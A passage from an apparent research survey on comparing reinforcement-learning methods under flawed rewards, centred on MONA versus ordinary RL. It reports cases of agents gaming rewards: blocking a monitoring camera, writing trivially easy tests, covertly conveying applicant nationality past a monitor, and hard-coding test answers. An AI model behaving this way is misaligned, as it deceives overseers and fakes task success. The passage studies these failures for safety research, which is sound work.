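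Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in step with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible gain, while a larger one risks over-optimising the proxy. Each doubling of the data supports an increase of only about 0.7 in K. The theory gives the rate at which K should grow, but its upper and lower bounds are too far apart to determine K's value.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, the tests favoured the square root. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for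 the exact formula.

The experiments also measured an upper limit on performance, because Aouad and colleagues chose the number of samples at which the gold score was highest. Someone without access to the gold model could not have made that choice. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, rather than training any policies.

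The strictest limit on divergence is sometimes less safe than a looser one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and training made the policy favour it. A regularisation coefficient controlled how strongly training held the policy near its starting point. Raychev and colleagues then had a 32-billion-parameter gold judge compare the stories and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players.

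The weakest regularisation tested, a coefficient of 0.002, gave the highest peak gold rating, 1122, while the strongest, 0.1, gave 357. Peak ratings mostly fell as the coefficient rose, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. If regularisation works like early stopping, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the strongly regularised runs may have stopped well before their peak. Longer training or a weaker judge could have favoured more regularisation. A fair comparison tests each method at several regularisation strengths, because a shared setting may suit one method and hold back another.

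### An accurate judge can be a poor trainer

Raychev and colleagues also found a rank reversal between "thinking" judges, which reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges, which gave the verdict directly. At every model size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train policies, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In five of the eight, the gap was larger than sampling error in the comparisons would explain.

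More training on the fixed set did not always make a judge more useful either. A thinking judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent. This can happen because accuracy on a fixed set does not show which answers the judge gets wrong, as with the two imaginary proxies that each ranked 75 percent of pairs correctly.

The result depends on the gold judge, which was an answer-only model from the same family as the others and may have given higher ratings to policies trained by judges that scored stories similarly. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. Because a gold reward model is a substitute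 for human judgement, a policy can get a high gold rating by exploiting errors that the proxy and the gold model share.

### Choosing a checkpoint without seeing R*

The peak of a gold curve shows what a method could achieve if someone stopped it at the right moment. A real user cannot see that curve, so comparing peaks overrates methods whose gold scores rise high and then collapse.

Raychev and colleagues report a case in which the better method depends on whether someone can stop the run at its peak. They compared a thinking judge trained for the task with an untrained version of the same model, using each to train a policy. The trained judge's policy reached the higher peak, a gold rating of 803, but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy was rated 542.

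Picking the best checkpoint after the fact also rewards luck. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true performance, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 3 points too high on average. With fifty checkpoints, it will be about 4.5 points too high, so a method can gain 1.5 points just because its developers saved more checkpoints.

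*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which proposes a way of training language models on branching chains of reasoning, measured the effect of the selection rule on 24 training runs. Compared with stopping every run at the same budget, picking each run's peak score afterwards added an average of 1.98 points to the existing methods and 1.71 to the new ones. The main results held under both rules, but the leading method changed in several comparisons where the gap was less than a point. According to the paper, most studies in its field do not state which rule they used.

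*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) uses a fairer procedure for agents that work in a computer terminal. For every method, it selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on a separate set of validation tasks, and it uses the benchmark scores only for the final report. A method that deteriorates late in training can still be compared at an earlier, better checkpoint. This procedure gives no protection against the reward's flaw if the validation tasks share it.

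Biddulph and Carroll selected checkpoints to trace a curve rather than to find the best checkpoint. Starting from the earliest checkpoint, they repeatedly kept the next one whose observed reward was at least 0.05 higher, and they always included the one with the highest observed reward. This spreads the measurements over the whole range of optimisation pressure without using R* to choose them.

An evaluator who has R* can report each method's true score at three checkpoints: the last one, the one with the highest R, and the one with the highest R*. A user without R* can't identify the third checkpoint, but its score shows how much a better stopping rule could add.

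### Unequal tuning and feedback

Choosing the learning rate, network size and other settings raises the same problem as choosing the checkpoint. An evaluator who tries thirty settings for a new method and one for its rival gives the new method more chances to do well. The evaluator should give each method the same tuning budget and choose its settings by a score that a user could compute.

Comparisons should account for feedback on the true objective in the same way, because even a little can change the result substantially. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit. Training on that reward alone lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.32. When Wang checked the true outcome of 5 percent of the responses and used the results to correct the reward, accuracy reached 0.98, the same as with checking every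 response. Crediting the whole difference to the learning algorithm would be misleading, because only one version received feedback on true outcomes.

Wang puts a price on each training episode, each check during an episode and each check of the final outcome. The main comparisons then give each method the same budget for evidence. The ranking may depend on the prices, so an evaluator should state them and try more than one set.

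The timing of feedback also matters. Developers can collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run into k such rounds adds β · d · log k to the gold score, if each round covers an equal distance and the coefficients stay the same. With the invented coefficients above, a run that ends at d = 5 gains 1.39 with one round and 2.08 with two. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but if it holds, a method with fresh feedback could beat a rival that optimises in the same way. If the purpose is to compare the optimisers, both should receive the same number of comparisons on the same schedule.

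### A reward tuned on one of the competitors

Even a shared reward can favour one method. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, training an agent and adjusting the reward based on the result. A reward adjusted until it works with one algorithm may work badly with others.

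Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its true performance is the number of time steps, out of 200 per episode, in which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. They ranked the rewards by the true performance of the resulting agents, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. A reward's rank under one setting was therefore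 almost no help in predicting its rank under another.

They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that human experts had written. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, the DDQN algorithm achieved an average total of 232,055 over its training run, while A2C achieved 107. Booth and colleagues had picked out this case because the difference was so large. When they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs per algorithm, the difference shrank but was still statistically significant. The midpoints of the new intervals are about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

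These results are a problem for *ablation studies*, in which researchers remove one component of a method to see whether it helps. If they designed the reward with the component in place, performance may drop when they remove it only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. Comparisons with a rival method have the same weakness if researchers designed the reward using only the new method.

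Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the grid world in one-hour sessions. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted it, meaning that a reward they had discarded did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure may be too high, because the threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 points on an average of ten runs, and the DDQN average had changed by more than 90,000 when the researchers repeated the measurement. Each participant's discarded rewards were also compared with the submitted one under all three algorithms, and one win was enough to count as overfitting.

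Another common failure was simpler. In 53 percent of cases, the submitted reward did not express the task correctly in every layout. Participants tended to rate how good each situation was and forget that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far from the water, the best policy for that reward was to stay by the water and never eat.

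Of the 107 rewards, the true metric gave the best true performance when used to train PPO and A2C, but DDQN and Q-learning did better with other rewards. Their misspecification loss with those rewards was negative because rewards for intermediate progress made the task easier to learn. The "trained on R*" row in a crossed comparison is therefore not necessarily an upper limit, and an evaluator should check that each method can learn from R* at all.

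One remedy is to write several plausible rewards before running any method and report results for all of them. Another is to let each method's supporters tune a reward under the same time limit, then train every method on every reward. If a method wins only on the reward its own supporters tuned, its lead depends on the tuning.

### Several methods on the same flawed rewards

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies many of these precautions. It compares ways of correcting a flawed reward in four simulated tasks: pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and the tomato-watering gridworld. Every repair method starts from the same flawed reward. In the insulin task, the flawed reward represents the cost of treatment and the true objective is the patient's health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.

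The proposed method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the flawed reward and collects preferences between that policy's episodes and those of a reference policy. It then learns a correction to add to the reward, and repeats the process. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. The rival methods include learning a new reward from preferences alone, learning a correction without PBRR's restrictions, and keeping the flawed reward while penalising distance from the reference policy.

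The scores use a common scale on which the reference policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 1:

scaled score = (J_R* − reference) / (trained on R* − reference)

All the methods train their policies with PPO, so a method's shortfall from 1 is its misspecification loss in these units. The study does not repeat the comparison with other training algorithms. It therefore ranks ways of repairing a reward but does not show which optimiser copes best with an unrepaired one.

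In each round, every method that used preferences received 361 of them in the traffic task and the gridworld, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The researchers simulated these preferences from the true reward. They also gave the method that learns a new reward some episodes from the reference policy, so that PBRR would not be the only method with them.

The tuning favoured PBRR's rivals. For the methods that penalise distance from the reference policy, the researchers used the true reward to choose the type and strength of the penalty. In three of the tasks they searched 28 combinations, and in the pandemic task they took the best setting from earlier work. They also tuned PBRR's correction network on data that included episodes from a policy trained on the true reward, so the paper's statement that PBRR never had such privileged access is not quite right. They tuned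 the networks of the other preference-based methods in the same way, so this probably did not determine the ranking.

In all four tasks, PBRR matched or beat every rival by the end of the preference budget. In every task except traffic control, it was significantly better than each rival in at least one round, with nine random seeds. A significant lead in one round out of many is a lenient standard, but no rival outperformed PBRR in any task after the first round of preferences.

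Some rival methods eventually reached similar scores, but their performance rose and fell as they received more preferences. The paper calls such methods "impractical without ground-truth evaluation", because a user could not tell a good round from a bad one. Comparing each method's best round would have hidden this weakness.

The researchers also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually declined in the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward still contained errors that showed up only in longer training, so PBRR's lead on that task applies to the training length tested.

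## Comparing short-horizon approval training with ordinary reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about how far ahead training should count an action's consequences. *Ordinary reinforcement learning* (ordinary RL) reinforces an action according to all the reward that follows it in the episode. *Short-horizon approval training* reinforces an action according to only its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. Farquhar and colleagues call their version Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is the method in the earlier example of a rank reversal.

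### What each method reinforces

In state s, ordinary RL favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[ γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the terms in brackets are the rewards from later steps. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The *approval* A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a formula. It can take a long time to make the estimate, but it must not use the action's outcome.

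The difference matters most for preparatory steps, which earn no immediate task reward. Ordinary RL reinforces such a step if it leads to more reward later, even if nobody understands why, whereas MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it.

One of the MONA test environments is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. R gives 1 point per box and deducts 0.01 per step, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both in.

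Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the tampering route takes 18. Their returns are 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and 2 − 0.18 = 1.82, so ordinary RL learns to tamper. Now suppose MONA's approval is the return an honest expert would get from the agent's next position. A step along the honest route leaves the expert 5 steps from finishing, so the approval is 0.95. A step towards blocking the camera leaves the expert 7 steps away, so the approval is 0.93. MONA therefore takes the honest step, even if the overseer has never thought about the camera.

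This protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns an optimal policy for R if approval equals the future reward under the best policy for R. In the camera grid, that policy tampers. They also prove that if approval equals the future reward under an expert's policy, MONA earns at least as much of R as a perfect imitation of that expert. MONA can therefore outperform its overseer, but it will usually collect less of R than ordinary RL.

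### Forecasts or observed results

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued against short-horizon training, and Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, defended it.

Ngo's main objection was that forecasting an action's results is much harder than observing them. In ordinary RL, the overseer can wait for the reply to an agent's email before rewarding the agent. With short-horizon training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Similarly, a programmer can reward wins in Go without understanding any of the moves, but an approver would have to judge each move. Shah agreed that approval is a significant handicap when people can specify the reward correctly. He thought the overseer could still be more capable than the agent, for example by hearing AI systems debate an action before rating it.

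Ngo also pointed out that any approval function can be turned into an ordinary reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total that MONA maximises, r(s, a) + A(s, a). Ordinary RL has the same best actions if its reward for moving from s to s′ is

Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. A short horizon therefore doesn't make the best policy safer by itself. Nor does it stop an agent from thinking ahead, since thinking ahead may help it predict what the overseer will approve. Shah accepted both points, with the caveat that the conversion is practical only for small sets of actions.

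His case for approval was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic policy optimal, but a small error in approval is unlikely to. In CoastRunners, a person judging each turn of the boat would not have approved of circling in the lagoon. Ngo replied that approval good enough to train a capable agent must include forecasts of distant outcomes, which brings back the same dangers. A small flaw in how the overseer judges could also distort the approval of many actions at once.

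The size of the feedback errors alone does not determine which method loses more, because both have the same worst-case bound. Suppose the feedback on each action is wrong by at most ε, an episode has T steps, there is no discounting, and both methods optimise perfectly. Under ordinary RL, the errors can add εT to the score of a bad policy and take εT from the score of the best one, so the loss in true performance can reach 2εT. Under MONA, the agent can lose up to 2ε at each step by choosing the wrong action, so its total loss can also reach 2εT. Shah's argument therefore needs evidence about which mistakes overseers make and whether agents can exploit them.

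Shah and Ngo also disagreed about what the overseer should see. Shah assumed that both methods would use the same information, so an overseer could watch a whole episode before rating each action. Ngo answered that this gives up the safety benefit. If the agent's early actions mislead the overseer into overrating a later state, and the overseer sees that state before rating, the overseer will approve of the actions that led to it. Farquhar and colleagues later adopted the stricter rule that approval must not depend on observed consequences.

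Forecasting an action's consequences can mislead the overseer. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book and may be swayed by it. When Filan raised this case in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview with one of the MONA researchers, Lindner accepted that such a plan could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. The danger arises when the overseer can foresee the payoff but not the harm. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff won't reward the preparation, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it.

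### Writing the tests as well as the program

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten to twenty held-out tests per problem to measure R*.

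The experiment used 649 problems for training, another 500 for evaluation, and ten random seeds for each method. Both methods received the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary RL let the program's reward influence how the agent wrote its tests.

Ordinary RL reached a higher measured return than short-horizon approval training but a lower score on the held-out tests. The model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. In Lindner's example, it writes a test that checks only that an empty list gives zero, then writes a program that always returns zero.

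The reward weights made this worthwhile. The rating of the tests counted one-tenth as much as the program's reward, and each character of the program subtracted 0.002 points. In the following invented case, the rater gives thorough tests a score of 1 and easy tests 0.8.

| Strategy | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, then 400 characters of code that pass 90% of them | 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
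| Easy tests, then 100 characters of code that pass them all | 0.08 | 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.88 |

Ordinary RL trains the model on total reward, so it learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the choice of tests only on the reward for that step, which is 0.10 for thorough tests and 0.08 for easy ones, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

If the rater had scored the fuller and the trivial tests equally, MONA training would not have favoured either. When Filan asked about this, Lindner said that the rater probably scored fuller tests higher, even though its instructions did not mention them. He considered the rater a reasonable model of a person, who would also find trivial tests odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Both methods used the same rater, so the comparison between them still holds, but MONA's good result may have depended on the rater scoring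 fuller tests slightly higher.

The starting point was also artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model recovering skills it already had.

### A score that honest work cannot reach

In the loan experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The agent was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at it.

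Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the best honest score was known. They first labelled each application by whether income exceeded expenses, then reversed a random 30 percent of the labels, and finally assigned nationalities to match the labels. Nationality therefore predicted every label, while the applicant's finances predicted 70 percent. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the most an agent could expect without using nationality was

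0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Across five random seeds, ordinary RL scored well above this ceiling and MONA scored close to it. The monitor gave almost no penalties to either. An evaluator who looked only at decision scores and monitor reports would have preferred ordinary RL.

A score above the ceiling is evidence of a violation only if chance cannot explain it. An honest agent's score on a random sample of 1,000 applications has a standard error of about 0.03, so an honest agent could plausibly score 0.43 but not 0.9.

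To confirm the cause, the researchers changed each applicant's nationality but kept the rest of the application and the correct label the same. The ordinary RL agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change. The ordinary RL agent's summaries had conveyed nationality indirectly, through differences in how they presented the same facts.

This second check can catch violations that the ceiling misses. An agent that uses nationality in 40 percent of cases and guesses in the rest scores 0.4, the same as a fully honest agent. If an evaluator swaps the nationalities, the first agent's score drops to −0.4, while the honest agent's stays at 0.4.

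The experiment is weaker evidence that the monitor taught the agent to hide its behavior. The team later discovered that it had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward in one run, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality instead of penalized, and the results were almost the same. The agent probably avoided mentioning nationality from the start because of its earlier safety training.

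MONA's first-step reward did not encourage the agent to include the financial facts it would need for the decision. Lindner thought the agent included them anyway because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so it could repeat everything relevant. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries unless the overseer also rewarded useful content. Stronger training might also teach the agent to use accidental traces of nationality in a summary at the second step, since doing so would still earn a reward at that step.

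### Changing the horizon and the quality of approval

The researchers used the camera grid to try horizons between those of MONA and ordinary RL. With a horizon of M steps, the agent learns from M steps of reward and relies on approval for everything later. MONA has a horizon of 1, and ordinary RL has a horizon of 50, the length of an episode. They used value iteration, which calculates the best actions exactly, so imperfect learning did not affect these results.

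When approval was accurate, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where tampering took fewer steps and eventually from most starting positions.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9 points, almost as much as a box is worth. With these errors, the one-step agent often failed the task. A longer horizon helped because the agent could rely more on actual rewards, and at some horizons, which Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps, it still usually succeeded without tampering. Worse approval raised the lower end of this range, because the agent needed more steps of real reward to become competent, while tampering still took the same number of steps.

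Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it tampered less than it did with very noisy approval. In a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes can't use this result to choose the horizon.

Lindner described random noise as a fairly benign kind of error. It has no tendency to reward blocking the camera, but a systematic bias could reward it, for example if the overseer liked any move that made the next push easier. The experiments provide little evidence about whether Shah's claim holds under such a bias.

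A longer horizon can sometimes reduce performance. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent takes the first path and collects 91 points. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. A three-step agent takes the first path again. Farquhar and colleagues use a case like this to show that a shorter horizon does not guarantee a lower return. For the same reason, a short-horizon agent can begin a long hack without planning it, if the first steps happen to look good.

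The grid experiments also included neural networks trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Ordinary PPO learned to tamper in two of three runs. The published plot shows the run with the highest observed reward, which favours runs that tampered, so the success rate across all three is more informative. MONA learned the intended behaviour even when it started from a policy that always tampered, so its benefit here cannot come only from failing to discover the hack.

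### When outcomes leak into approval

An overseer can make better forecasts by trying the action and seeing what happens, but this can restore the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed model that made the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval instead of asking a language model to rate the summary.

The agent was still learning one step at a time, but reward hacking returned because the approval now included the later reward. Summaries that conveyed nationality led the fixed model to make more "correct" decisions, so those summaries received more approval. When the researchers changed the nationality, the agent's performance fell, as it had under ordinary RL.

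Farquhar and colleagues rank possible approval methods by how much each depends on outcomes. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less cautious overseer judges whether the action would help if the agent continued, without seeing what the agent does next. They used this second kind of approval in the experiments comparing MONA with ordinary RL on the loan and coding tasks.

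Consulting a better forecaster is riskier. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary conveys nationality, correctly predict a high score for it, and lead the overseer to approve it. In the extreme case, the overseer runs the whole episode and calculates approval from its rewards, which turns MONA into ordinary RL.

This experiment supports Ngo's reply about watching whole episodes. It also makes his objection about performance more pressing, because an evaluator cannot assume that MONA's overseer will have the information that makes ordinary RL effective.

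### How far the results reach

MONA's measured return is lower almost by definition, because only ordinary RL is trained to maximise total R. The lower return would look much the same if MONA were safer, less competent, or both. The comparison is useful because of the held-out tests and the nationality check.

The environments were also designed to contain multi-step hacks, so, like the 2017 gridworlds, they do not show how often such hacks occur in practice. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent in quite this way. He said the team had started with more realistic settings but struggled to get any reinforcement learning to work in them. Another environment, a simulated auction, gave inconclusive results.

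MONA does not remove hacks that fit within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Lindner said that this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, and that the penalty for long programs was meant to prevent it. Whether a hack fits within a single step depends on how long the designer makes each step. If a step is an afternoon of programming, MONA gives the agent no reason to prepare a hack for the next day, but it can still reward one completed that afternoon. Shorter steps make it harder to complete a hack within one step, but they require more judgements from the overseer.

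In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. That advice may be out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes agents that often hard-code answers to tests or exploit the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to. These reports strengthen the case for testing alternatives to ordinary RL, but they are not evidence that MONA would have prevented the behaviour, because hard-coding an answer can be a single-step hack.

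### A reproduction with learned approval

In the camera grid, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task honestly, which a real overseer would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this perfect approval with approval learned from examples.

Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to tampering. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The table compares the best run of this kind with the original results. The last column gives the share that did neither, which is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

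| | Ordinary RL | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Did neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

Heath took the first two columns from data that the original team had released instead of repeating the training, although he did rerun the value-iteration experiment. The learned-approval result is new. In that run, the agent avoided tampering but usually failed to finish the task. Its average true return was −0.363, while an agent that wandered for all 50 steps without pushing in a box would score −0.5.

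Learned approval may not be the cause. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps amount to only about 31 full episodes, compared with 20,000 in the original training. With so little training, the agent may not have learned enough to tamper, whatever the approval rewarded. Heath acknowledges this and says that longer training could lead to either competence or renewed hacking. Heath also ran most settings only once.

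To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need to run ordinary RL and MONA with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps. If neither method led to tampering, the zero in the last column would not be evidence for or against learned approval. If perfect approval already produced the intended behaviour most of the time, the classifiers would be the likely cause of the failures.

### A fair test of both methods

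A fair test would train both methods on the correct reward as well as the flawed one. Farquhar and colleagues trained only on flawed rewards, so their results do not show how much performance MONA loses when the reward is correct, which was Ngo's first objection. Filan suggested measuring this in Go, where the reward for winning is correct. A program that plays as well as a strong amateur would provide the approval, and the test would measure how far beyond that level a player trained with MONA could get. A task like this would measure the performance loss that Ngo and Shah agreed exists.

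The test of the flawed reward should include ordinary tasks, not just tasks chosen because they allow multi-step hacks. The test should also include approval with realistic, systematic mistakes rather than random noise. Human overseers could rate some of the actions, and the evaluator could then reproduce their typical errors in a larger simulation.

Two comparisons are useful. The first gives both methods identical feedback, so they differ only in whether later rewards reinforce earlier actions. This isolates the effect of the horizon, and the MONA experiments with language models used this design. The second gives each method the feedback that suits it best, on the same total budget. Ordinary RL can then use observed results, and developers can spend more on careful forecasts for MONA. A developer choosing between complete systems needs the second comparison, because MONA's forecasts may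 cost far more than checking a result.

As with a KL penalty, the evaluator should check whether stopping ordinary RL earlier would have done as well as MONA. The same precautions about tuning, seeds and checkpoints apply.

A report of such a test should give the share of episodes in which the agent achieved the goal without hacking, got a high reward by hacking, or did neither. It should count single-step and multi-step hacks separately. It should also include results for an untrained agent, because an agent can avoid tampering with the camera simply by never moving a box.

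## Deciding which unrewarded intermediate steps should count

Trained systems often leave out steps that earn no reward of their own. MONA can miss a useful step if the overseer undervalues it, and ordinary RL can miss one if the agent never discovers that it leads to reward later. Whether an evaluator should penalize a method for leaving out a step depends on why people wanted that step.

### Three kinds of step

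An *instrumental step* matters only because it helps to reach the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of protecting the queen in chess. An evaluator has no reason to penalize a program that gives up its queen and wins. If the program loses the game, the defeat already lowers its score, and a separate deduction for the queen would count the same mistake twice.

A *required step* is part of what the designer wants, even if skipping it leaves the final outcome unchanged. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents on tasks such as returning an order. Its reward is 1 if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything necessary, and 0 otherwise. The paper acknowledges that an agent can break the company's rules by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still earn the full reward. An ideal test should record that episode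 as a failure.

People may also expect a step that the task does not need. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent on an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms collecting keys and treasure. The agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration, because it picked up more diamonds. It also left the demonstrated route to use a key that had reappeared, which the researchers had not known could happen. A test that checked for every step of the demonstration would have penalised this. For the same reason, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tool calls when they test coding agents on complex tasks.

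### The deciding question

An evaluator can ask the designer whether they would still object to skipping a step if the outcome and all side effects stayed the same. If they would, the step is required and R* has to include it. If not, the step matters only through its effects, and the evaluator should score those effects instead.

Suppose an agent gives two customers the same correct refund but asks only one of them to confirm it. A company that wants customers to make the decision themselves will object to the unconfirmed refund. A company that uses confirmation only to catch mistakes will not, provided mistakes are equally rare without it. Confirmation is therefore required for the first company and instrumental for the second. The evaluator should find out why the company wants confirmation before seeing which methods skip it, since it is tempting to classify steps in a way that favours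 a preferred method.

Side effects include anything else that changes when the agent skips the step, such as the loss of an audit record that someone will need later. If the designer objects only because the record would be missing, the evaluator can make the record part of the outcome and let the agent produce it another way.

"Outcome" has to mean the range of outcomes over many runs, because a single run may succeed by luck. Suppose an agent moves a database to a new system, and the move fails 2 percent of the time. The agent loses 100 points if the move fails without a backup, 5 points if it fails with one, and 0.5 points for making the backup. On average, it loses 2 points per run without a backup and 0.6 with one. But the agent that skips the backup does better in 98 percent of runs, and 50 test runs have a 36 percent chance of including no failures. The backup is an instrumental step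 whose value is easy to miss in a small test. An evaluator can reveal that value by deliberately making the move fail in some runs, without awarding points for the backup itself.

### When the agent settles for the means

Rewarding an instrumental step directly, to stop an agent from skipping it, can have very bad results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this using an example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

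- In the *common state*, "move" takes the agent to the intermediate state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. The true reward is 0 per step.
- In the *intermediate state*, "move" always takes the agent to the goal. The true reward is −1 per step.
- In the *goal state*, the agent earns M and then returns to the common state, whatever it does.

"Stay" keeps the agent in the common or intermediate state. Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

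Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to reach the intermediate state, and the proxy pays 1 there instead of −1.

| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the intermediate state and stay there | 1 | −1 |

The policy with the highest proxy reward has the lowest possible true reward. The goal gives 20 points, but the agent can visit it only about once every 102 steps, so it is worth about 0.2 per step. The agent can collect the intermediate reward at every step, so staying in the intermediate state maximizes the proxy reward whenever that state's reward is above about 0.198.

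The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying in the intermediate state is worth 20 points on the proxy and moving on is worth about 23, so the agent continues to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 100 points and moving on is worth about 41, so it stays there. An evaluator who tested the bonus only with the lower discount factor would miss the problem.

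Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment vulnerable. It has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and some low-reward states that lead towards high reward and are easy to revisit. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, so in other environments these properties suggest a risk of failure but do not prove it.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment may ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer periods. If the proxy rewards each short success, and a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the system can earn more reward by repeating the short exercise than by curing anyone. The researchers expect that a provider would notice and fix this fault, but another intermediate goal might cause the same problem.

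### How a learned reward can contain the same mistake

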